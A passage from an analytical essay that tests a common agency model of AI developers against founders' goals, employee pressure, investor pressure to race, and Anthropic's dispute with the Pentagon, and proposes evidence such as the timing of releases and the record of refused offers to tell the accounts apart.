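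The model can treat goals like these as losses for which a principal must compensate the founders. Its fit then depends on whether any realistic offer is large enough. If the founders would give up a limit on use for $1 billion, common agency describes them reasonably well, but if no amount would persuade them, the offers affect only how much the company loses by refusing. The same founders may accept an offer on some decisions and not on others. Anthropic, for example, held to its limits on military use but withdrew its pledge to pause unilaterally, partly because of competition.

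A third objection is that a developer is often too divided to count as one agent. The events at OpenAI in 2023 are the strongest evidence for this. The directors, the chief executive and the staff wanted different things, and the outcome depended on who could remove whom and who could leave. The theory can partly account for this by treating employees as principals who set conditions for their work. Employees have tried to apply this kind of pressure at several companies at once. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that staff at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged their employers to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demands.

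Employees acting alone have much less influence than employees who threaten to leave together. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that tests whether alignment methods work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% but stayed. Neither had the bargaining power of the 700 employees who threatened to leave together with a job offer from Microsoft. But treating staff as principals doesn't make the theory fit when the decision-makers disagree among themselves, because its main results require an agent with consistent preferences.

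The most damaging objection to using the model for questions about racing is that most principals may agree that the developer should move fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that competition between countries adds to the pressure from investors. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing, the company makes self-improving AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. An investor who buys shares on those terms is unlikely to pay for a delay.

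If all the principals preferred the same plan, common agency and a single-goal account would predict the same conduct. Common agency would also predict that the developer earns less than it would if the principals disagreed, because principals who agree don't have to outbid one another.

Complete agreement is unlikely, though, at least on releases. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to persuade investors that they are growing quickly and governments that their models are safe. OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. This could give investors most of what they wanted while avoiding what governments feared most. It is harder to compromise this way on the pace of research, because it is the same for every backer.

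### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Release timing would be a good place to start. If researchers could see the confidential targets in funding deals, they could check whether developers released products or cut testing short just before a deadline. They would have to compare these releases with those of companies that had no deadline at the time, since a company may also hurry because a rival has launched a product.

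Changes in a principal's power would also help distinguish the accounts, especially changes unrelated to the developer's own views. Court rulings on the Pentagon's designation, for example, strengthen or weaken the department's threat. The table gives the results that would favour each account.

| Evidence | If offers drive conduct | If founders' goals drive it | If principals agree on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
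| Releases near payment deadlines | Bunch just before them | No bunching | No bunching; releases are early anyway |
| A court strengthens a government's threat | Limits on use weaken | Limits stay | No clear prediction |
| A safety funder makes a large offer and loses | Other backers pay more | Little change in what they pay | No such offer appears |
| Two developers get the same official request | Responses differ with their dependence on the government | Responses differ with their founders' views | They resist if it costs speed |

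After the appeals court ruled against it in September, Anthropic asked for a rehearing and announced no change to its limits. This is weak evidence that the founders' goals shaped its response, because a company motivated by money would do the same if it still expected to win in court.

Records of offers that developers refused would be the most useful, because completed deals can't show what a losing bidder was willing to pay or whether its bid raised the price for everyone else. Board minutes and court cases sometimes reveal refused offers, but such disclosures may become rarer. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If a threat succeeds in private, outsiders see only the developer's decision, which may look voluntary.
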